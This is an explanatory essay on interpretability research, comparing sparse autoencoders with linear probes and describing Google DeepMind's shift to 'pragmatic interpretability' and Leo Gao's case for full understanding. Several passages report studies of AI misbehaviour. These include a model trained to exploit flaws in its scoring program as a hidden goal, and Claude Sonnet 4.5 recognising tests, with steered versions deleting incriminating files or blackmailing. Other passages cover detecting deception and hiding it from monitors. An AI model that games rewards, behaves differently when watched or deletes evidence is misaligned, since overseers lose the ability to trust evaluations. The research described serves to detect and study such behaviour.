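The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. When Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated the two collections, one feature seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, so the linear probe probably also benefited from what they had learned from the SAE.

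Sam Marks, the first author of the auditing game described in the first section, objected that such experiments do not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical to it, so an SAE could describe that concept correctly and still do badly on labels chosen by people. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a description of the model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to catch harmful requests.

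### Other tests on known concepts

This experiment alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change course, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Even on tasks made harder by few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, SAE probes did not consistently beat the simpler methods. The result that matters most to the colleague who wants a lie detector comes from Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems and found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

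SAEs also did poorly when researchers used them to change models. Peng and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues tried to make a model mention a concept by strengthening the feature for it, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons, also with disappointing results. Their set-up later became part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, so the test proved more reusable than the method. Some later work has had better results, including on removing concepts from image generators.

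A more basic problem is the reconstruction error, which Google DeepMind reports is still significant and shows no sign of going away. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that were part of the error in smaller ones. The error therefore isn't just noise from overlapping directions, and a researcher who reads only the named features may miss a concept that matters.

### Personal information at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, found a practical use for SAE probes. It needed to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons it could not train a detector on real customers' messages, so it needed one that worked on real messages after being trained on artificial examples.

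Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that SAE probes performed better under this change than probes trained directly on activations. The SAE probes scored 96% on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, while the same language model scored 51% when prompted to find the information. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire sells interpretability, and its own report contains two reasons for caution. In a comparison on artificial data, SAE probes did not beat ordinary probes on all-English text. And a smaller language model that Goodfire trained for the task found as many items as the SAE probes when the boundaries had to match exactly, and more when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues that once a company is running a model and an SAE alongside its main system, it can reuse them to add probes for new tasks at almost no cost.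 That is plausible, but Rakuten's result covers only one task. Goodfire suggests that Japanese text, word-by-word labels and a smaller SAE may explain why its findings differ from earlier ones.

### Concepts nobody had listed

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly concern known concepts. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent can collect examples and train a probe. An SAE has an advantage when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts to look for. For instance, a researcher might ask which concepts predict clicks on a headline and find that surprise is one of them.

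Researchers have used SAEs in this way to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. They used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but work across several layers, to find that a model can plan ahead while writing poetry. Peng and colleagues also propose looking for concepts that bias a model's decisions or predict people's health. Their paper appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026, but the two positive results it discusses in most detail date from 2025.

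SAEs may not be the best tool for discovery either. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in datasets about as well with an ordinary probe as with an SAE, by reading the texts that activated the probe most strongly. In the discussion of the March 2025 post, a Google DeepMind researcher said it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

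The auditing game was a harder discovery task for SAEs. Marks and colleagues first taught a model about supposed flaws in the program that would score its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, which gave it a hidden goal of getting high scores from the program. Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model. Three found the goal, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model, with no access to its weights or training data.

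Since the successful teams had both weights and data, the game doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Marks accepts that searching the data by meaning was a good alternative, and concludes that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. Developers have their own training data, so they can legitimately search it this way. But the search would fail if no document revealed the goal, and the game didn't test whether SAEs would still work in that case.

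Marks himself attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what is wrong but cannot get examples that isolate it. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier of professions might then rely on gender, and no amount of this data would show whether it was using gender or profession. Researchers could look through the SAE features it uses and switch off those related to gender. Marks and colleagues had some success with this, but deleting gendered words also worked well. One critic in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up often, since people willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect better examples instead.

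### What the scores measured

Google DeepMind's team says it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make activations readable. New designs reduced reconstruction error for the same number of features, but the team did not know how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly write that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

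Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, built from 3,200 directions they had chosen. Some directions appeared often and others rarely, as in real models. Four SAE designs each reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common directions. If real models are similar, an SAE could reproduce a model's activations well and still miss a rare concept, such as an intention to sabotage a test.

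They then compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they had fixed or restricted some of the weights at random values. On real activations the scores were close:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

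Trained SAEs may still be better than chance, because one of the partly random versions had room to learn. Each of its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical, but a direction of length 1 could still include a learned part of length 0.6, which is a lot in 2,304 dimensions. Even so, anyone who claims that a new SAE has found a model's real concepts now has to show that it clearly beats these versions.

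Tests closer to actual use can also be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench. Two of them, which switch off features and measure how probes respond, could give an SAE worse scores as it received more training. One of the two is modelled on Marks's method for removing gender. The most reliable measure was based on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, but even that had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design.

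Chanin found that reconstruction error distinguished between SAEs more clearly than any measure of usefulness did, which helps explain why the field optimised reconstruction error for so long. After changing a design, a researcher could see within one training run whether the error had fallen, but noise would have hidden a small gain in usefulness.

### Whether earlier tests would have changed the investment

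A test like the one on harmful requests needs a few thousand prompts and an SAE, so researchers could have run one in early 2024. How much they should have learned from a failure depends on how mature SAEs were. Suppose they gave SAEs a 50% chance of transforming interpretability. If a transformative tool fails a given test 20% of the time and an ordinary one 80%, one failure lowers that chance to 20%, and three independent failures lower it to about 2%. But an early version of a transformative tool might fail 60% of the time, in which case one failure lowers the chance only to 43%, and three lower it to 30%. These numbers are illustrative, and several groups tested SAEs on the same family of models, so their failures were not fully independent.

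Supporters could therefore have reasonably answered an early failure by promising better SAEs. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and they mention a new design, the Matryoshka SAE, that reduced some known faults with a fairly small change. The choice of task would also have mattered, because a test of detection in 2024 would probably have discouraged people, while a test of discovery might have encouraged them.

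Earlier tests would still have been worth running, mainly because they would have changed what people worked on. Researchers could have learned a year sooner that linear probes need little compute and are very good at detection, and that SAEs are more promising for discovery. Fewer people might then have spent 2024 reducing SAEs' reconstruction error. Google DeepMind believes it would have progressed much faster.

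### Gemma Scope 2 and later use

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second, larger collection of SAEs, even though it still gave basic research on them a low priority (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders for following a computation through several steps. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to produce it. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets people explore safety-relevant features of the largest model in a web browser.

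Other people use collections like this without repeating the work. Much of the evidence against SAEs came from such reuse. Chanin used an SAE from the first Gemma Scope to measure how noisy the tests were, and Smith and colleagues used others for their comparison.

It is harder to argue that later uses justify the whole investment. SAEs have produced some real discoveries about models, one commercial detector that a specially trained model could match, and success in an auditing game where a text search also worked. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. These results are a reasonable return for one tool among several but a poor one for the field's main project, which is roughly what Smith and colleagues concluded. However, the money spent training existing SAEs can't be recovered, and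 using them now costs very little. The team of five would have good reason to search Gemma Scope 2 for features it hadn't thought of, but much less reason to spend its two years training its own SAEs.

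## Choosing tasks and settings: Google DeepMind's change of approach in 2025

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they had stopped trying to work out everything a network computes, partly because they were disappointed with SAEs. They now choose problems that they think people must solve for AGI (roughly human-level AI) to go well, and use whatever method suits each problem. They call this pragmatic interpretability. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader Neel Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, describes Nanda as having moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", which corresponds to moving from the bet to the tool in the worked example.

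### Why the researchers changed course

Google DeepMind gives several reasons why a complete account of a large model still looks far off:

- A model can spread a concept over several layers as well as several neurons.
- When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading answer.
- Current models reason at length, call other programs and respond to the results, and they choose their words partly at random. An account of a single step leaves most of this unexplained.
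- Networks that people design to be readable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced models.

The researchers suspect that networks have some clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure. If they are right, the last quarter of a complete account of a network could take far more work than the first three-quarters.

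Models have also become more interesting to study. Before 2025 there were hardly any examples of a model behaving differently because it had recognised a test. Researchers have also become better at building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault, such as a hidden goal. Because researchers know the fault, they can check whether a method finds it. Ambitious work could use the same test cases, so this isn't an argument against it. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on such tasks too.

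### From a theory of change to a test

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda describes how his team narrows down its options. It starts with everything it could do to help AGI go well and keeps the problems that seem essential. From these it selects the ones that suit interpretability researchers' skills and that it can study on today's models. These skills include working with activations, investigating one strange behaviour in depth, and coming up with unexpected explanations.

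What Google DeepMind calls a focused project then goes through five steps. One of its own examples is close to the lie detector that the team of five is considering:

1. **Theory of change:** people need to be able to catch an AI system that is scheming against them.
2. **North Star:** the researchers choose one intermediate goal that would help, such as detecting deception in future systems. They could instead have chosen to identify hidden goals, which would lead to a different project.
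3. **Proxy task:** since they can't study future systems, they choose a measurable task on today's models, such as detecting when a model lies about having faked software tests.
4. **Simplest method first:** they try changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering it, training a probe, or making it continue an answer that they have begun. They develop something more complicated only if these methods fail.
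5. **Validation:** they try the method on different data and look for ways in which success at the task might not bring the North Star closer.

A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star. Reconstruction error, the usual measure for SAEs, fails this test. Before anyone can use the deception task, they must find natural examples and show that the model was deceiving people and not just confused. Google DeepMind thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples exist. For the team of five, this is another reason to collect examples of known deception before building a detector.

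Researchers can also make a proxy task more like the future by adding artificial restrictions. For example, people may be unable to judge the output of a system much cleverer than they are, so researchers could imitate this by not reading a current model's output themselves and showing it only to a weaker model.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the team, carried out a focused project on misleading cues that sometimes appear in training data and can't realistically be removed, such as hints that the model is in training. As a proxy task, they trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed, including one that altered the updates to the model's weights. They eventually succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations.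 This method can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

### Exploration with a time limit

Exploratory projects begin without a task. Researchers choose a robustly useful setting, follow their curiosity for a fixed period, and then look for a task that tests what they think they have found. Google DeepMind aims for two weeks and recommends stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is. If researchers still have no task at the end, they can extend the period once, again with a time limit.

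The test has to involve something other than interpretability's own concepts. For example, a feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than a vector, made from prompts about tests, that changes how often the model blackmails people.

A rough calculation shows when two weeks is long enough. Suppose one idea in ten is great, and three months of work always reveals whether an idea is great. In 48 weeks a researcher can spend three months on each of four ideas or two weeks on each of 24. The short trials will identify more great ideas on average if two weeks is enough to recognise a great idea more than one time in six. The calculation leaves out the time needed to develop the ideas, and the chance of recognising an idea like Darwin's in two weeks might be much lower than one in six.

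Google DeepMind admits that "robustly useful" is a fuzzy and subjective description. Its main examples are:

- **How reasoning models compute their answers:** standard techniques often fail here, and progress could help explain why a model put a security flaw in important code.
- **Worrying behaviour in models that people already use:** studying it could help researchers build lie detectors, audit models or correct the behaviour.
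- **Model psychology:** this includes whether models have goals, beliefs or intentions.
- **A proxy task that has already proved good:** studying it in more depth could produce better methods or further tasks.

It excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms. These differ so much from the most advanced models that a curious researcher could easily spend months studying a quirk found nowhere else. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out projects on them, but expects such projects to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task.

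The researchers exclude model organisms despite valuing them highly as test cases. One commenter on the post argued that model organisms are often better than natural examples, because future systems will differ from today's in ways that researchers can build in. For instance, people can sometimes extract a secret by making a model continue an answer that begins "My secret plan is", but this may work only because current models don't recognize the trick. Researchers could train a model to recognize it and test whether methods that use activations still work. Someone replied that this would test one specific prediction, but doubted that exploring a model organism without such a prediction would reveal much that applied elsewhere. The commenter largely agreed, but still wanted more work on methods for using model organisms.

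Google DeepMind also prefers settings that few people have explored, because discoveries are easier to make there. That advantage disappears as other researchers arrive, even if the setting remains relevant to many theories of change. For example, the researchers still think splitting activations into meaningful parts, as SAEs try to do, could help with many plans, but so many people have worked on it that the next person will probably add less.

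Even a good setting may not give a project enough direction. The researchers examined records of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts. Anything the model learned in this training should have left traces in the records. They tried two North Stars: discovering strange behaviour in future models, and finding out whether reinforcement learning causes models to recognise tests. They found that the model sometimes recognised tests and sometimes expressed apparent frustration, as in "My trust in reality is fading". The work was much less productive before they had a North Star. They often recommend combining exploration with provisional tasks in this way, especially to less experienced researchers.

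### What the approach expects others to reuse

A focused project aims at one identified problem, and if its theory of change is wrong, the result may have no other use. Exploring in a robustly useful setting is closer to the team's third policy, which is to choose projects for reuse from the start. However, even when a setting is relevant to many plans, some discoveries made there may not be useful to all of them.

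Google DeepMind expects methods to be reused more often than facts about particular models. Future systems will differ from today's, so most insights into a current model won't help with them directly, but those insights can show which ways of investigating models work. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they found features for people and things the model knows, and for those it doesn't. By strengthening these features, they could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question. Google DeepMind thinks this mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for discovery than for what it revealed about invented answers.

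Such a claim about a method needs to be backed by a comparison with simpler methods. A claim to understand a model needs to be backed by a correct prediction instead. That understanding helps with safety only if it explains behaviour that matters for safety.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Google DeepMind's main example of a focused project. Its theory of change is that people need to know how well aligned future models are. Its North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when people test them, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

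Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the work in more detail. The main test used 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting files that showed the model's own misconduct. The model took no misaligned actions, but in more than 80% of cases it said that it might be in a test. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer and found that, in the test scenarios, features for fake or fictional content were more active in the final model than in an early version.

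The researchers then collected 14 vectors that might represent recognition of tests. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts. To make one of these four, they subtracted the model's activations for "The following is a real scenario" from its activations for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each vector in turn, at every position in the text. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, provides a comparison:

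| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it might be a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | More than 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | More than 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Roughly 8% is the largest effect that any of the 14 vectors had on one test. Most gave between 0% and 5%, so 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Recognition of tests could explain most of the apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 in the first test, but very little of it in the second.

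The main possible confounder is that a vector might capture something besides recognition of tests. If it also contained part of a direction for ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model less ethical whether or not the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic cannot rule this out, but considers it less likely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The financial test is also weak evidence against it, because a vector that removed ethical behaviour might have led to some crimes there, and none of the vectors did.

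Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for misaligned behaviour in these scenarios. As a control, Anthropic steered the model with ten random SAE features. This produced no misaligned actions, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the activations. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own.

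The best vector came from a pair of prompts, but SAEs were also useful in the audit. Anthropic used one to discover that the relevant features had grown stronger. In the longer conversations, two vectors clearly increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the pair of prompts about real and fictional scenarios.

Anthropic ran the same kind of experiments on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project with model organisms that behave differently during evaluation. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked whether Anthropic could steer the model in the opposite direction while people were using it, so that it always thought it was in a test. That might reduce the kinds of misbehaviour that the tests cover, provided it didn't make the model worse at its work.

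### When a reasoning model turns back

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also supervised by the Google DeepMind team, wanted to know what a model learns when it becomes a reasoning model. Their paper *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for ordinary ones, and more often went back to try another approach.

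They began without a proxy task. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared the probabilities that it and its base model, the version before this training, gave to each possible next word. One measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

*D* = sum over possible next words of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the reasoning model's probability for a word and *q* is the base model's. If the two models give every word the same probability, *D* is 0. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 1%. If all other words are grouped together as one alternative, *D* is about 1.6.

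The large differences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and backtracked. When the base model continued from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, the students set themselves the task of bringing the base model close to the reasoning model's performance with as little help as possible.

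Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, describe the hybrid they built:

1. A small SAE sorts the reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or turning back.
2. For each kind, they train a steering vector that makes the base model take that step.
3. The base model writes the answer. Where the two models would choose the same next word, the hybrid uses it.
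4. Where they disagree, the SAE identifies the kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations.

The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The results depended heavily on how the reasoning model was trained. Some models were trained by reinforcement learning and others by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. The table compares two reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

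| Training and test | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, school maths | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder maths | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation, school maths | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation, harder maths | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across all model sizes and three tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also changes those abilities.

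The vectors may have brought in knowledge from the reasoning model, because the researchers trained them to predict its next words. Controls on two reinforcement-learning models suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap for these models. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random, it closed only 20–28%, and with random directions it did worse than the base model. The poor results for distillation are harder to interpret, and Venhoff and colleagues accept that their vectors may have failed to capture abilities the base model had.

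Other work suggests that the slogan about "how" and "when" is too simple. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), researchers found a direction in a base model's activations that caused backtracking when they added it to the reasoning model, but not when they added it to the base model. In that case, the base model had a relevant signal but did not yet backtrack in response to it.

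Reasoning models also sometimes misjudge when to backtrack and how long to reason. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), forcing an answer to begin with "Okay" consistently triggered backtracking. Imposing this style improved performance by up to 60% on arithmetic problems with altered rules. On other tasks, models did better with shorter reasoning than they used by default.

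Google DeepMind counts the project as a success although the task has no direct connection with safety. It reasons that the setting already matters, so the task only has to show that the insight is true. The method may well be more reusable than the conclusion, since Venhoff and colleagues suggest using it to study the changes made by other kinds of training, including alignment training. They also found a new use for SAEs. When they retrained one of their small SAEs from different random starting points, 93% of its features matched on average, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

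### Beliefs behind the approach

The approach depends most on the belief that research should pay off within about ten years. Google DeepMind gives two reasons for this belief and thinks either is enough to support part of its approach. The first is that AGI may arrive within a few years. The second is that research progresses faster when people can check their work along the way, and long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. This second reason would apply even if AGI were 20 years away.

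Faraday's work fits the second reason. He built a simple electric motor and a generator decades before Maxwell's equations, so he could have shown that his ideas worked. The argument is weaker for a programme of proofs that produces no measurable result until someone completes the last step. Someone who expects AGI to take several decades and considers such a programme essential has little reason to accept the ten-year limit.

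The Google DeepMind researchers also assume that the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to today's language models, and that partial understanding can be useful. If either assumption is wrong, good results on current models could be misleading. Their argument depends less on the goal of making AGI go well. They think that people who simply want to understand networks should also test their insights on objective tasks, though such people have less need for a North Star.

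### Objections to proxy tasks

Any measure can become misleading when people try hard to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, identifies this as the approach's main risk. Google DeepMind gives the example of a detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception. It proposes to keep looking for ways in which success on the task could fail to bring progress toward the North Star, and to change the task when that happens. This works only if researchers notice the failure, and they may have nothing to check against for systems that don't exist yet.

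Jack Lindsey, whose five-person team at Anthropic did the steering work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during research. The Sonnet audit shows why. Many vectors stopped the model from saying it was being tested without making it blackmail anyone. If the researchers had looked for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that simply made the model behave worse. They could safely improve how well the steering suppressed recognition of tests, but they could not optimise for misbehaviour if its rate was to remain informative. Google DeepMind accepts that this approach works for Lindsey's team, but doubts that it would suit most researchers.

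Some critics object that scoring all methods the same way will drive out research that helps people understand models. Working with activations takes more effort than changing a prompt, but researchers who do either would compete on the same score. If funders and colleagues look only at that score, projects that teach people something about a model will end when they lose to a simpler method. Even the projects that survive may not provide understanding. For example, one recent method uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words, and its developers acknowledge that the description can include things the activations don't contain.

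Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can measure understanding, for example by having researchers predict which small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. It also welcomes complicated methods that do better than simple ones. This leaves room for research that soon leads to a prediction, but not for research that takes years to produce one. David Bau (2025) answered the post in *In Defense of Curiosity*, using the history of Venetian glassmaking. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for full understanding, and Richard Ngo objected to planning for impact at all.

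Others ask how this work fits into an overall plan for alignment. Fully understanding an AI system might one day let researchers be certain that it was reporting its beliefs honestly, but nobody claims that probes and steering vectors could do that. Nanda answers in his interview with Wiblin that no method will provide such certainty, so developers need several imperfect safeguards. He thinks a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would still be very helpful.

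That plan works much better if the safeguards fail in different cases. Google DeepMind expects interpretability to help here, because evidence from activations may have different weaknesses from evidence in a model's words. But if a model had learned in training to hide deception in both its activations and its words, adding a probe to a monitor that reads its reasoning might achieve little.

### Work since the announcement

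Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability already had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers in 2025. The field's boundaries are loose, though, because the people the review names have such varied interests.

The most informative revision in 2026 concerns the reasoning models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported only that the hybrid had recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The version of the paper presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026 tested nine pairs of models and found the large difference between reinforcement learning and distillation. The original insight held in its first test but applied to fewer models than its title suggests.

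Google DeepMind's researchers have also published informal updates, now as the Language Model Interpretability team. Joshua Engels, a member of the team, says he wants a general picture of how a model behaves in real use, in training and in tests. Researchers could use it to discover new behaviour, find the causes of known behaviour, or notice that two kinds of behaviour tend to occur together. This continues the work on Gemini 3 Pro's training records and could help with many theories of change.

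None of this evidence compares the approach with an alternative. The Sonnet audit and the reasoning study are successes that supporters chose as examples, and Google DeepMind doesn't report how many of its two-week explorations found nothing.

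## The case for full understanding as the most reusable result

In December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks completely. Google DeepMind announced that same month that it had given up this goal. Gao says in the comments that he is giving his own opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

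### Knowing why a method works

Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply. He argues that the better people understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working and the sooner they can see that it is about to fail. He compares the alternative to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs, without knowing what will break it later.

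Suppose the team of five finds that its lie detector responds when a model recalls the true answer and then writes something else. The team can then predict that the detector will miss a model that avoids recalling the truth. A 95% score on a test alone would give the team no reason to expect this failure.

Gao also argues that behaviour alone often can't show what is going on inside a model, such as whether it is scheming. He compares two ways to find a fault in a program. A programmer can add print statements, which display a few values as the program runs, and then guess at the cause. Each run gives her only a little information, and the results together can mislead her. Or she can use a debugger, which pauses the program and lets her inspect everything in it, so she may notice several wrong assumptions at once. The comparison makes interpretability look somewhat easier than it is, because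 people wrote the program and named its variables, but nobody has labelled the parts of a network.

In the worked example, the complete account of a language model was worth 100 in only one of four scenarios. If understanding carries over as Gao expects, it might be worth 100 in all four. With a 4% chance of finishing, the bet's expected value would then rise from 1 to 4, but if the chance is only 1%, the value falls back to 1. Gao therefore needs evidence both that researchers can reach this understanding and that it carries over.

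### A circuit for choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from start to finish. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences.

The researchers looked for a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. They concentrated on attention heads, components that carry information between words. Each head gives every earlier word a weight and copies information mainly from the words with the highest weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the circuit uses 26 of them. Its three main groups work in sequence:

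1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads register that the name has appeared before, and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pass this on, which lowers the weight that the next group gives to "John", the subject.
3. Name mover heads, which now give most weight to "Mary", copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on one sentence, but replaced a head's contribution along a single path with the one it made for a sentence about three unrelated people. If the model's preference for "Mary" then dropped sharply, the head mattered on that path.

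The researchers tested the whole circuit with mean ablation. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. The averages preserved what all such sentences have in common, but not which name appeared twice. With only the circuit intact, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names was 87% as large as in the full model.

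An incomplete circuit can pass this test. A simpler version of the circuit, which left out heads that Wang and colleagues knew to be involved, came even closer to the full model. When they disabled all the name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Other heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, perhaps because this makes its mistakes less confident. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should do equal damage if the circuit is complete. It did for random sets of heads, but for the worst sets they could find, the results differed by up to 87% of the model's original preference.

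The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. Since it relies on a repeated name, they inserted a sentence about Mary so that both names appeared twice before the model predicted one. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that people could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Networks with few connections

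Gao's main evidence comes from models that his team built to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the usual kind of network for language models, in which nearly all weights are zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, so each neuron can interact with only a few other parts. The procedure has four stages:

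1. **Training:** the model learns to predict Python code. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It tightens this limit over the first half of training, until in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 remains.
2. **Tasks:** the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark.
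3. **Pruning:** for each task, an optimisation program searches for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similarly small parts) that still does the task well. It fixes every other node at its average activation over the training data.
4. **Reverse test:** the researchers disable only the nodes in the circuit. If the model then fails, the circuit is necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

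The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the mark and the second's to copy its type to the point where the quoted text should end.

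Gao says his team can use half a dozen neurons and attention channels to explain behaviours about as complex as the one in GPT-2 small. The 2022 circuit had over two dozen heads of 64 channels each, and didn't explain the model's ordinary layers of neurons. The new ablation is also stricter because it uses averages over all the training data. These don't preserve what the sentences in one task have in common, so the circuit has to supply more of the information itself. But Gao accepts that the two results are harder to compare because Wang and colleagues explained a model that already existed.

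Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is direct evidence that understanding can carry over from one model to another, though all of these models were transformers that had learned to predict Python. An unfamiliar kind of AI would be a much harder test.

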